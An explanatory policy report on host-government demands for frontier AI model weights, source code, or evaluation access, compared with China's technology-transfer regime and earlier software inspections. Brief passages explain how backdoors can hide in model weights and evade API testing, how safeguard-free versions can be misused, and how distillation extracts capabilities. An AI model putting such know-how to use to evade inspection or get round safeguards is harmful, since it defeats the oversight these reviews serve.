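# When host governments demand access to frontier model weights or source code

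## What can a government ask an AI company to hand over?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models and sell their use in other countries. A host government is the government of a country where a foreign company offers its model. The home government is that of the developer's own country, and its export law binds the developer wherever it sells. The United States is the home government for Anthropic and a host government for any Chinese developer with American customers. An access condition is a host government's requirement that a developer disclose something to be allowed to sell there, which can be anything from a safety report to a complete copy of the model.

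The company's home government can also restrict foreign access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order treated access to a model on the company's own servers as an export, a position that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel. If that position holds, a home government can block a foreign tester's account as well as the transfer of model files abroad.

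Governments also ask AI companies for users' prompts and conversation histories, or for limits on what a model may produce. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes such demands. They concern a model's users and raise questions of privacy and free expression that a demand for the technology itself does not.

### What the developer holds

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, software runs huge quantities of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the output misses its target. The result is a very large file of numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months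 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that produce and use the model's weights. Training code prepares the data and adjusts the weights. Serving code, or inference code, loads the finished weights and computes a reply to each request. Many products add a "harness", software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and enforces some of the rules on its behaviour.

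The source code does not contain the weights. A government with only the training code would know the procedure but lack the data, the chips and the months of computing needed to carry it out. Even a faithful rerun would produce different weights, because training starts from random values. It is much easier to use the weights without the training code. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models with serving code but no training code, and people who download them can run the models on their own machines.

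A legal demand for "the source code" is ambiguous if it does not say which code it means. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak did not include the weights of the Claude model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, so nobody could run Claude with it. Competitors could still study and imitate the tool, and Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought the details of Anthropic's internal systems might also help attackers get around safeguards.

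Evaluation reports record what a developer's tests showed a model can do in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology, how hard the testers tried to bring those abilities out, and how well the safeguards held. Developers publish a summary, often called a "model card", and keep the fuller record inside the company.

### Six demands, in order of intrusiveness

| Demand | What the government receives | What the developer can take back |
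|---|---|---|
| Documents and evaluation results | The developer's account of its own tests | Nothing, though the content ages |
| API access | Replies to its testers' inputs | The access, but not the replies |
| A version without safeguards | Replies that the public product would refuse | The access, but not the replies |
| White-box access on the developer's premises | A view of the model's internals | The access, but not what inspectors learned |
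| Source code | The methods for training, serving and guarding the model | Nothing, once a copy has left |
| A copy of the weights | The working model, given software and chips | Nothing |

The order is approximate, since inspectors may learn less from reading source code in a locked room than from a month with an unguarded model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists API access, source code and weights together as things a request may cover.

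Documents are the least burdensome thing for a developer to provide, but they vary widely in detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the range. The least detailed is a bare attestation. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The most detailed are full reports with methods, thresholds and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. The transcripts may be hazardous, since they can name pathogens or expose a weak safeguard. A government that reads only documents also depends on the developer's choice of tests. If the company tested the model only with its safeguards on, the results will understate the danger from someone who bypasses them.

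An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the government's testers send inputs over a network and receive outputs, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Anyone can buy API access to most released models, so a government gains from demanding it mainly when it wants to test a model before release or in greater volume than customers are allowed. The tests show only how the model responded to the inputs testers tried. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

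The developer can close the account at any time, but whoever recorded the outputs keeps them and can use them to train a "student" model to imitate the stronger one. This is called distillation, and it means that some of the technology gets out even through the ordinary commercial product. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In April 2026 the White House announced measures against Chinese developers who build rival chatbots by extracting the abilities of American models, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

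Testers who want to know the worst a model can do need a version without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the training to refuse, and the developer can switch the classifiers off. Testers can then see whether the model is unable to help with a cyberattack or was only refusing to. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could also use this version to help carry out a cyberattack. The developer can withdraw access afterwards but cannot undo the results of its use.

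With white-box access, inspectors can read and change the activations, the values the network computes on the way to an answer. They can use gradients, which show how changing each weight would alter the output, and they can retrain a test version to see whether hidden behaviour surfaces. They can do all of this at the developer's offices, or through a special interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Testers can still work out facts about a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next fragment of text, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model itself.

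Source code shows how the company trains its models, how it serves them and where its software has flaws. For a rival, the training methods may be the most valuable part. A company that loses control of a copy will not get it back. TechSpot (2026) reported that copies of Claude Code's source appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours of the leak. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that the code remained online in various forms despite Anthropic's efforts.

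With a copy of the weights, a government can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it for its own purposes, remove the safeguards and pass it on. The best evidence on the consequences comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. It adds that the largest models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run, which limits the danger at the frontier mainly to well-resourced actors. Governments usually have those resources. Giving a copy to one ministry is a much smaller step than publication, and the ministry may guard it well or promise to delete it, but the developer has no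 reliable way to confirm that the copy is secure or has been deleted.

### Inspection and transfer

The six demands can be divided more simply into inspections and transfers. In an inspection, the government examines the model or the code while the developer keeps every copy. In a transfer, a copy passes to the government or to a recipient it names, which becomes a custodian, an organisation that holds the weights and must protect them. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what the government can do once the developer stops cooperating. It can still run the model after a transfer of weights, but after an inspection it has only notes and findings.

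A government can ask for a copy of a company's source code or weights, or ask only to inspect them. Auditors use "clean rooms", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as digital environments, isolated physically or logically (by software, for instance), for analysing sensitive information with less risk of exposure. An inspector can read source code there and leave without a copy.

The term "white-box" can blur the distinction between access to a model and possession of it. Charnock and colleagues use it for the ability to view and change a model's internals, including through an interface that doesn't transfer the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses it for possession of the weights, the training data and the process that produced them. A statute that required "white-box access" without defining it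 could mean either.

Transferring weights deserves particular care because it is so quick. The Chinese developer Z.AI has already released an open model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model that size is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would move its eight trillion bits in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the transfer would take about 27 minutes. Real connections run somewhat below their rated speed, but the transfer would still take far less time than the months spent on training.

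### Four reasons for asking

The disclosure a government needs depends on what worries it, and four motives account for most of the demands.

One reason a government may ask for access is safety. It wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It can find this out by inspecting the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the stakes, with only querying for a minor update and white-box access for a model that is far more capable than earlier ones. Even their highest level of access doesn't require a copy of the model to leave the developer's control.

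A government may also fear that the supplier, or the supplier's home government, has built in a way to extract data or make the system fail on command. Reading the source code is the natural check for conventional software, and it still makes sense for a model's serving code. But a model can also carry a backdoor in its weights, a behaviour planted in training that a particular input triggers. Reading the code won't reveal it, and testing through an API is an unreliable way to find it. The government therefore needs both the serving code and white-box access to the model, plus some assurance that the version it inspected is the one its citizens are using, all of which it can have without a transfer.

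A government that wants to build up domestic industry needs the materials themselves, because an official's findings do little for a local company. Weights give that company a strong model to adapt at once, while training code and data methods help it build the next one. Distilling the developer's model through its API is a partial substitute, but distillation needs an existing teacher model and cannot by itself push past the frontier. Since a safety review can proceed without a copy, the developer has some reason to suspect an industrial motive when a government demands weights in the name of safety. That suspicion can be wrong, because the government may only distrust testing on equipment that the developer controls.

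The last motive is to protect services that rely on a foreign model, such as hospital systems and tax offices, in case the supplier withdraws or the supplier's government orders a cut-off. The June 2026 directive showed that users in allied countries could lose a frontier model overnight, and RUSI expects it to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty". The directive also increased interest in models that users can download and keep, many of them Chinese, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

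Protection against a cut-off requires a copy, but the government need not hold it. In escrow, a third party stores the material and releases it only if a specified event occurs. Microsoft voluntarily promised a similar arrangement in April 2025. It said it would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend service. A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), written for Microsoft, said the company also offered AI models that run on a customer's own equipment, even with no outside connection.

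A deposit of back-up code may be enough to keep email and databases running. For a frontier model, the deposit would also have to include the weights, and the host country would need enough chips to run them. The deposit would become outdated as the developer improved the live service, so a government worried about a long cut-off would have to ask for a new copy with each major release.

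## What did earlier demands for technology in return for market access achieve?

China has the best-studied record of trading access to its market for foreign technology. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) reports that many developing countries made the same bargain by the 1970s, and that many later relaxed it while China continued. Critics call the Chinese version forced technology transfer, meaning government pressure on foreign firms to hand technology to local firms or authorities in return for market access. The Chinese government rejects the term, and argued in a September 2018 white paper that foreign companies had signed the contracts voluntarily and earned well from them. Both accounts can be true of the same contract, because a company may sign willingly when the alternative is to stay out of the market.

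### How the pressure worked

China obtained much of the foreign technology through ownership rules. In many industries a foreign company could invest only through a joint venture, a business co-owned with a Chinese partner, and a foreign equity cap limited its share. From 1994 the cap in car assembly was 50%, and a foreign carmaker could have at most two partners for the same class of vehicle. The Chinese partner, usually a state-owned enterprise, sat on the board, supplied engineers and managers, and watched how the products were made. The jointly owned factory needed the foreign company's drawings to build the cars, so no clause had to require the company to hand them over.

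Licensing rules also favored the Chinese side. Under 2001 regulations, a foreign company that licensed technology to a Chinese one had to cover the licensee's losses if a third party sued for infringement. It could not forbid the licensee to improve the technology, and any improvements belonged to whoever made them. Separate rules for joint ventures generally limited technology contracts to ten years, after which the venture could keep using the technology. Chinese companies dealing with each other had more freedom to negotiate these terms.

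Officials rarely put the remaining pressure in writing. Foreign investors needed approval for the project, its environmental effects and often the product itself, and officials had wide discretion over each decision. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, reported in 2018 that officials often conveyed their expectations orally and that companies kept quiet for fear of retaliation. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, also described rules that "force or induce" companies to transfer technology to their joint ventures in exchange for approvals. This evidence is hard to check, because outsiders can't verify anonymous complaints and the lack of a written order doesn't rule out an oral one.

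### Cars and trains

Volkswagen set up its first Chinese joint venture in Shanghai in 1984, and General Motors followed in 1997 with a venture that included a joint engineering centre. Foreign-branded cars from such ventures came to dominate the Chinese market. The state-owned partners collected half the profits and had little reason to risk money on their own designs. In 2012 He Guangyuan, a former minister of machinery industry, compared the joint-venture policy to opium.

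The Chinese carmakers that later became strong, such as BYD and Geely, developed largely outside the big joint ventures. They hired people and bought parts from an industry the ventures had helped create, but their breakthrough came with electric cars, where foreign firms had less of a lead. China lifted its cap on foreign ownership for electric cars in 2018 and for all passenger cars in 2022. In 2023 Volkswagen bought about 5% of the Chinese electric-car maker Xpeng and arranged to use its technology in cars for the Chinese market.

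Technology transfer went faster in high-speed rail. China's Ministry of Railways was the only large customer, so it could require the transfer in its purchase contracts. In 2004 it invited bids for trains able to run at 200 kilometres an hour, and foreign manufacturers could bid only with a Chinese partner to which they would transfer the designs. Kawasaki of Japan took part in an order for 60 trains. Three came complete from Japan, six arrived as kits, and the Chinese partner, Sifang, built the other 51 in China. Siemens lost in 2004 because it asked for more than the ministry would pay, and it returned the next year with a cheaper offer.

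By 2010 Chinese factories were making faster trains that the ministry presented as China's own designs, a description that Kawasaki disputed. The factories learned quickly partly because Chinese engineers had already built experimental fast trains, one of which passed 300 kilometres an hour in 2002, and so could understand the problems a foreign design solved. The ministry also kept ordering trains in great numbers, which gave the factories constant practice. China's two state-owned train builders merged in 2015 into CRRC, the largest manufacturer of rolling stock in the world. A 2021 study of the sector by Lin, Qin and Xie found that, after the transfer, patenting in related technologies rose in the cities whose firms had received it.

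### The legal challenge and the change in Chinese law

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs in response. The USTR began investigating China in August 2017 and reported four findings in March 2018. It found that China used ownership limits and administrative approvals to press American companies for technology, and made them license technology on terms that favoured Chinese recipients. It also found that China directed and supported purchases of American companies to acquire technology, and supported intrusions into American companies' computer networks. Only the first two findings concern conditions for market access. The USTR estimated that all four practices together caused at least $50 billion in harm a year, so that figure does not measure the harm from access conditions alone. The first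 tariffs followed in July 2018.

The United States also brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), DS542, which challenged the licensing rules under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property but did not cover the unwritten pressure. In March 2019, while the case was pending, China deleted the disputed provisions on infringement losses and improvements, as well as the joint-venture rule on continued use of technology after a contract expired. On 3 June the United States asked the panel to suspend its work until the end of the year, and China agreed the next day, according to the panel's notice in the WTO's *China – Certain Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2019). The panel never ruled, and its authority eventually lapsed.

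The European Union's case, DS549, was broader. Its revised complaint, *China – Certain Measures on the Transfer of Technology* (2019), which the EU delegation sent to China on 20 December 2018, added a claim under the terms on which China had joined the WTO. *New EU Consultations Request on (Alleged) Chinese Forced Technology Transfer* (2018) describes the EU's argument that the joint-venture law and its regulation broke paragraph 7.3 of China's accession protocol. In that paragraph, China promised not to make approval of an investment depend on performance requirements, including technology transfer. The EU never asked for a panel, so the case stopped at consultations. The WTO has therefore not ruled on whether China's practice was lawful, or on how a complainant could prove pressure that officials apply orally.

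China's Foreign Investment Law, adopted in March 2019 and in force from January 2020, replaced the old joint-venture statutes. Under Article 22, the parties to an investment negotiate technology cooperation as equals, and officials may not use administrative means to force a transfer. Officials must also keep confidential any trade secrets they learn at work. The law's weak point is enforcement, because a company would have to accuse the regulator whose approval it still needs. The removal of ownership caps is easier to verify. By November 2024, China's national list of restrictions on foreign investment no longer included any for manufacturing, although limits remained in some services, including telecommunications.

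The United States and China then signed the "Phase One" trade deal in January 2020. Its technology chapter bars both governments from requiring or pressing companies, formally or informally, to transfer technology in connection with an acquisition, a joint venture, a licence or an administrative approval. Under the intellectual property chapter, authorities may ask for confidential business information only as far as they need it for a legitimate regulatory purpose. The two governments handle disputes through consultations at increasingly senior levels, not through a neutral panel. If consultations fail, the complaining side may impose countermeasures. In October 2025 the USTR opened an inquiry into whether China had kept its promises. The USTR's *Section 301* page lists this inquiry separately from the original investigation.

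### What companies reported afterwards

The longest series of survey answers about these demands comes from the US-China Business Council, an association of around 270 American companies. It asks members whether, in the past three years, anyone had asked them to transfer technology to China as a requirement for market access. Its *2025 Member Survey* (2025) gives ten years of results.

| Survey year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
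|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 21% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 13% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 4% | 12% |

The average fell from about 18% in 2016–2018 to about 8% in 2019–2024. The decline is real, but it began before the Foreign Investment Law and Phase One took effect. The tariffs, the removal of ownership caps and the growing skill of Chinese companies may all have contributed. Year-to-year changes deserve little weight. The 2019 and 2020 surveys asked about periods that overlap by two years, yet the share rose from 5% to 13%, so much of the movement probably reflects which companies answered.

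The rise in 2025 more likely came from the council rewording its question to include disclosure as well as transfer. Companies that had received such requests complained most often of weak confidentiality protection and of administrative procedures that required too much information. A government can give up joint-venture requirements and still learn a good deal by asking for documents during a review.

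In 2019, one in five European companies surveyed by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said they had felt compelled to transfer technology, twice the share in 2017, Wu (2019) reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Of those, 63% said it had happened within the previous two years. The American figure for the same year was 5%, which shows how much the answers depend on the question asked and the membership surveyed. The chamber published its survey only months after China adopted the new law, so the results cannot show the law's effect.

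More recent surveys suggest that the concern has shifted but not disappeared. China Briefing's *European Business in China* (2026) reports that 48% of the European chamber's respondents saw some opening of the market for 2025, up from 44% the year before. Among American companies, intellectual property protection rose from the tenth most pressing concern to the seventh, according to Sullivan's *Member Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 175 responses. In the same survey, 37% of respondents said that research done in China feeds into their products worldwide, so technology in these companies now flows out of China as well as into it.

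### What economists have measured

Estimating who gained from China's exchange of market access for technology requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Holmes and colleagues made that comparison using a model of several trading economies. The model centres on what they call technology capital, which is know-how that a company has built up through research and can use in many places at once, including plants abroad. In the model, China demands a share of that know-how in return for market access, and the company weighs the profits from the Chinese market against later competition from firms that have its technology.

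Holmes and colleagues used Chinese patents to decide the likely terms of such deals, and data on foreign investment in China to set the size of the main effects. Adding the bargain to the model made it fit the investment data significantly better. According to its abstract, the 2013 version of the study found large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries investing there. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015), a summary for general readers, divides the harm into short-term costs for the companies and a long-term cost to investment in technology worldwide. The long-term cost arises because a company that expects to give away part of its next invention has less reason to pay for it. These results rely on a simulated alternative and on how the model describes the deals, so they are better evidence for who gains and who loses than for the exact amounts.

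Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li looked for direct evidence of technology transfer in the car industry. Their 2020 working paper, also titled *Quid Pro Quo*, uses detailed quality ratings of vehicles sold in China between 2001 and 2014. General improvement in Chinese cars would prove little, since every carmaker was learning, so the study compares the pattern of strengths and weaknesses within each model. If a joint venture makes good engines and mediocre air conditioning, the researchers check whether its Chinese parent's own cars show the same pattern more than other Chinese cars do.

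There is good evidence that knowledge passed from the joint ventures to their parent companies, but the effect was modest. Bai and colleagues attribute roughly a tenth or less of the parents' quality improvement to the ownership tie. They traced much of the learning to workers who changed employers and to suppliers who served several carmakers. Neither route needs a shared owner, because a foreign company with a wholly owned factory in the same city would have trained the same workers and bought from the same suppliers.

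Jiang, Keller, Qiu and Ridley studied joint ventures across the whole Chinese economy in a 2018 working paper, using administrative records from 1998 to 2007. They found that technology reached the ventures and their Chinese parents, and that other companies in the same industry also benefited, more than they did from foreign plants without a Chinese co-owner. On this point the study is more favourable to joint ventures than the evidence from cars. However, foreign investors had tended to choose Chinese partners that were already bigger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies, so part of the partners' later success would have come anyway. The study also includes joint ventures that foreign companies would have formed without a rule requiring them.

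### Can such demands pay off for the host?

The argument in favour starts from the fact that know-how does not run out when shared. A foreign company may accept a smaller profit to enter a large market, and the host can take part of the difference in knowledge instead of money. Without such a demand, the company would share less than the host wants, because it earns nothing when a former employee starts a rival firm. Japan used similar leverage in computing. Its trade ministry let IBM manufacture in Japan around 1960 only after the company agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors, as Chalmers Johnson recounts in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). Those competitors later built a substantial computer industry.

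Sceptics answer that companies adapt. They can bring an older product and keep the next one at home, as carmakers often did in China in the early years. They can also invest less, or stay away. Protected partners may stop trying, as He Guangyuan complained. Retaliation is a further cost, which the model of Holmes and colleagues leaves out and which became large with the 2018 tariffs.

The strategy also depends on how much companies need the market. In Sullivan's survey, 95% of American companies said their Chinese operations were at least somewhat important to staying competitive worldwide. Few countries' AI markets are that important to foreign developers. Carmakers also could not easily leave China because they had sunk money into factories there. An AI developer that serves customers from data centres abroad can withdraw from a country and lose little more than the revenue.

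### How far the comparison holds for model weights

Joint ventures passed on knowledge over years, mostly through people. Engineers learned why a part had failed, tried another design and took what they had learned to their next employer. A recipient with a copy of the weights can use the model without first learning in this way. A company in a joint venture could also protect itself by controlling the pace, teaching its partner one product while preparing the next. An AI developer can offer an older model, but the recipient gets all of that model at once.

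Model weights are closer to the three complete Kawasaki trains than to the 51 that Sifang learned to build, though the recipient can copy a model almost for free. A ministry could run the model for years without getting any closer to training its successor, because the files show the network's structure and size but not how the developer selected its data, which training runs failed or how engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months.

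Weights still give a competent laboratory a head start. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek took the openly published weights of Meta's Llama and of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and retrained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek had trained itself. The retrained models became much better at mathematics and programming. Meta's weights saved DeepSeek from having to build a base model of that kind, but the new ability came from R1. As with rail, the value of the foreign technology depended on the recipient's own engineers.

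The Chinese record is therefore a reason for a government that wants a domestic AI industry not to make weights its main demand. Local companies would depend on the government to make a new demand for every new model. The equivalent of the joint-venture factory is a local laboratory where the developer trains models alongside local researchers, who can later leave and use what they have learned. That would transfer more of the ability to build models, but it would take years, and the developer would have to agree to teach.

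## What happened when governments asked to inspect software source code?

Governments that ask to read source code usually say they are checking foreign software for hidden backdoors, not seeking know-how. In the main cases since 2003, companies let outsiders read code but strongly resisted handing over copies.

| Case | What the government sought | Where the code was read, and by whom | What reviewers found | How it ended |
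|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 2003 | Reassurance; Microsoft offered access to Windows code | Online and in Microsoft's centres, by government experts | Almost nothing public | Programme continues |
| Russia, mainly 2014–2017 | Review before approval for sale | Company premises, often outside Russia, by Russian laboratories | Ordinary flaws; no backdoor made public | Several companies refused |
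| Chinese banks, 2014–2015 | Code filed with the regulator | Rules suspended | – | Suspension in April 2015 |
| Apple in China, 2014–2016 | Source code | Apple refused | – | Apple kept selling |
| Huawei in Britain, from 2010 | Continuing review of network equipment | Huawei's centre in Banbury, by staff with British clearance | Hundreds of flaws, blamed on poor engineering | Ban from 5G networks in 2020 |
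| Smartphones in India, 2023–2026 | Review by test laboratories | No review known | – | Wording reportedly removed in 2025; no binding rule by February 2026 |

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003, when several governments were considering moving from Windows to Linux, whose code anyone can read. Members could read most of the Windows code for free over a secured connection and send experts to Microsoft's headquarters. Russia was among the first members, and China joined the next month. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, Microsoft added reading rooms called transparency centres, including one in Brussels and one in Beijing. Member governments have published almost nothing about what their experts found.

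Access to source code did not guarantee that a government would trust the software. In May 2014, eleven years after Chinese officials first gained access to Windows code, China's central procurement office excluded Windows 8 from new government computers. Microsoft then formed a joint venture with a state-owned Chinese electronics group, and in 2017 it announced an edition of Windows 10 that let Chinese agencies use their own encryption and remove unwanted components. China seems to have valued control over what ran on its machines more than access to the code.

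### Russia's reviews and the ArcSight case

Russia made source code inspection a condition of sale. A company that wanted to sell firewalls, antivirus programs or software containing encryption needed approval from the FSB, the security service, or FSTEC, a defence agency that counters cyber espionage. FSTEC's records show reviews of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 reviews in the three years to mid-2017, according to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017). If a company refused, officials could delay approval indefinitely or deny it. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and McAfee agreed to reviews.

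The companies controlled where and how Russian reviewers inspected their code. SAP held reviews at a secure site in Germany and banned recording devices and even pencils. McAfee held them at its own premises in the United States. Cisco let regulators see only small parts of its code, and searched those parts for exploitable flaws beforehand. Russia accredited the reviewers, who came from Russian testing firms such as Echelon, which describes itself as an official laboratory of the FSB, FSTEC and the defence ministry.

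Echelon's best-known job was its 2016 review of ArcSight, an HPE product that gathers activity records from across a network and alerts analysts to signs of an attack. The Pentagon relied on ArcSight to guard its networks, including one for secret information. According to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), former American intelligence officials said that a flaw in ArcSight could help an attacker hide an intrusion from the US military. HPE said that the reviewers had found no backdoor and that no code had left the site, a research centre outside Russia. The Pentagon agency that runs the military's networks had not asked to review the code, and HPE had not told the agency about the Russian contractor's review.

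Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the firm had found vulnerabilities in half of the foreign and Russian software it reviewed. Its president, Alexey Markov, said he must report them to the Russian government but does so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. If so, the developer can fix the flaw for all its customers, but those who are slow to install the fix are worse off, because a foreign government now knows about a flaw they still have. The Pentagon and the FBI were still using Symantec's antivirus software six years after Russia reviewed it in 2012, according to Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018), though Symantec had updated it many times since the review.

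Security experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Steve Quane of the security company Trend Micro, which refused a Russian review of a product it sold to the US military, told Reuters that top researchers can spot exploitable flaws just by looking at code. The Pentagon also warned that reviews might help Russia and China find vulnerabilities. EFF, an American digital-rights group, replied that companies and security professionals review code all the time, and that a product that depends on secrecy for its safety is badly designed. Microsoft took a similar view in December 2020, when it disclosed that the hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion had viewed some of its source code. It said this did not raise the risk to customers, because it assumes attackers know the code when it plans its defences.

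Reuters found no cyberattack that it could trace to a source code review. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who learned of a flaw through a review would have no reason to say so, and the attack would look like any other. However, attackers have many ways to find flaws without source code. The added risk is probably greatest for specialised security products, which few outsiders study and many sensitive networks use.

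Several companies decided that the Russian market was not worth submitting to source code reviews. Symantec stopped accepting government-mandated reviews in early 2016, partly because it thought one of the Russian laboratories was too close to the state, and did little business in Russia afterwards. McAfee ended its reviews in 2017. Micro Focus, the British company that had bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve them, according to Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017).

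The companies' home government had little power to intervene at first. American officials told Reuters that they could stop a review only if the technology had restricted military uses or the review broke sanctions. In December 2016 the United States imposed sanctions on the FSB over election hacking, which also kept companies from seeking the FSB approval they needed for their imports. Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* (2017) reported that technology firms lobbied for an exception, and in February 2017 the Treasury allowed them to keep applying for FSB permits. A home government can also hold back technology through export law, as China can with TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

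Congress required disclosure of such reviews but did not ban them. Section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars the Pentagon from buying many kinds of information technology unless the supplier reveals whether it has let certain foreign governments review the code. The Pentagon did not propose detailed rules until November 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rules cover reviews since August 2013 and exempt open-source software. The Pentagon estimates that about 4,100 companies a year win contracts of the relevant kinds. If it sees a security risk, it can attach conditions to the purchase, so a company that opens its code to win customers in one country may find it harder to sell in another.

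### China's bank rules and Apple's refusal

In December 2014 China's banking regulator and its industry ministry issued purchasing rules for banks, as part of a plan to make "secure and controllable" technology 75% of banks' systems by 2019. The rules would have required suppliers to file their software's source code with the regulator, which would have given the government its own copies, whereas companies kept every copy under the Russian system. Foreign business groups protested to a committee chaired by Xi Jinping, and the American government took up their complaint. Chinese regulators suspended the rules in April 2015, before they took full effect.

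IBM settled for something closer to the Russian model. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM had begun showing Chinese officials some of its source code in a controlled room. IBM said its procedures prevented anyone from copying or altering the code. The sequence suggests that companies resisted the filing requirement because it meant handing over a copy of their code, and that some would accept viewing in a controlled room to keep Chinese customers.

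Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, told a congressional committee in April 2016 that Chinese authorities had asked for the company's source code within the previous two years and that Apple had refused. Apple continued to sell iPhones in China, so refusing does not always shut a company out of the market. But Apple had unusual bargaining power because its suppliers employed huge numbers of people in China. It also made a concession on data storage in 2018, when it moved Chinese users' cloud data to servers run by a company owned by a Chinese provincial government. This made the data easier to obtain through Chinese legal requests.

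### Huawei and the problem of matching code to equipment

Britain ran the longest and deepest of these inspections. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, but the centre's staff held British security clearance and could examine the company's source code in a facility that met government security standards. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by an official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported on the centre's work to the National Security Adviser.

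The staff in Banbury read source code, but a telephone mast runs machine code, a long string of ones and zeros that people can hardly read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine code, which the maker loads onto the equipment. A supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship machine code made from something else, or ship the wrong version by accident.

Inspectors can close this gap by compiling the reviewed source themselves and comparing the result, bit by bit, with what is on the equipment. This works only if the same source always produces the same machine code, and often it does not. The compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and a different version of the compiler may arrange the same instructions in another order. The inspectors then have to work out whether thousands of small differences are harmless. They also need to check the compiler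 itself. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to a program whose source code contains none.

Huawei's process for building its software was too disorderly for this check to work reliably. The oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could not be confident that the code examined in Banbury was the code running in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes one product that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, in four versions. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

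The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 alone. The board concluded it could offer only "limited assurance" about the risks but ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In its next report, the board discussed a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence that Huawei could complete its promised reforms, according to Converge Digest. In 2021 the board saw considerable progress in some areas but no overall improvement in software quality over three years, Total Telecom reported.

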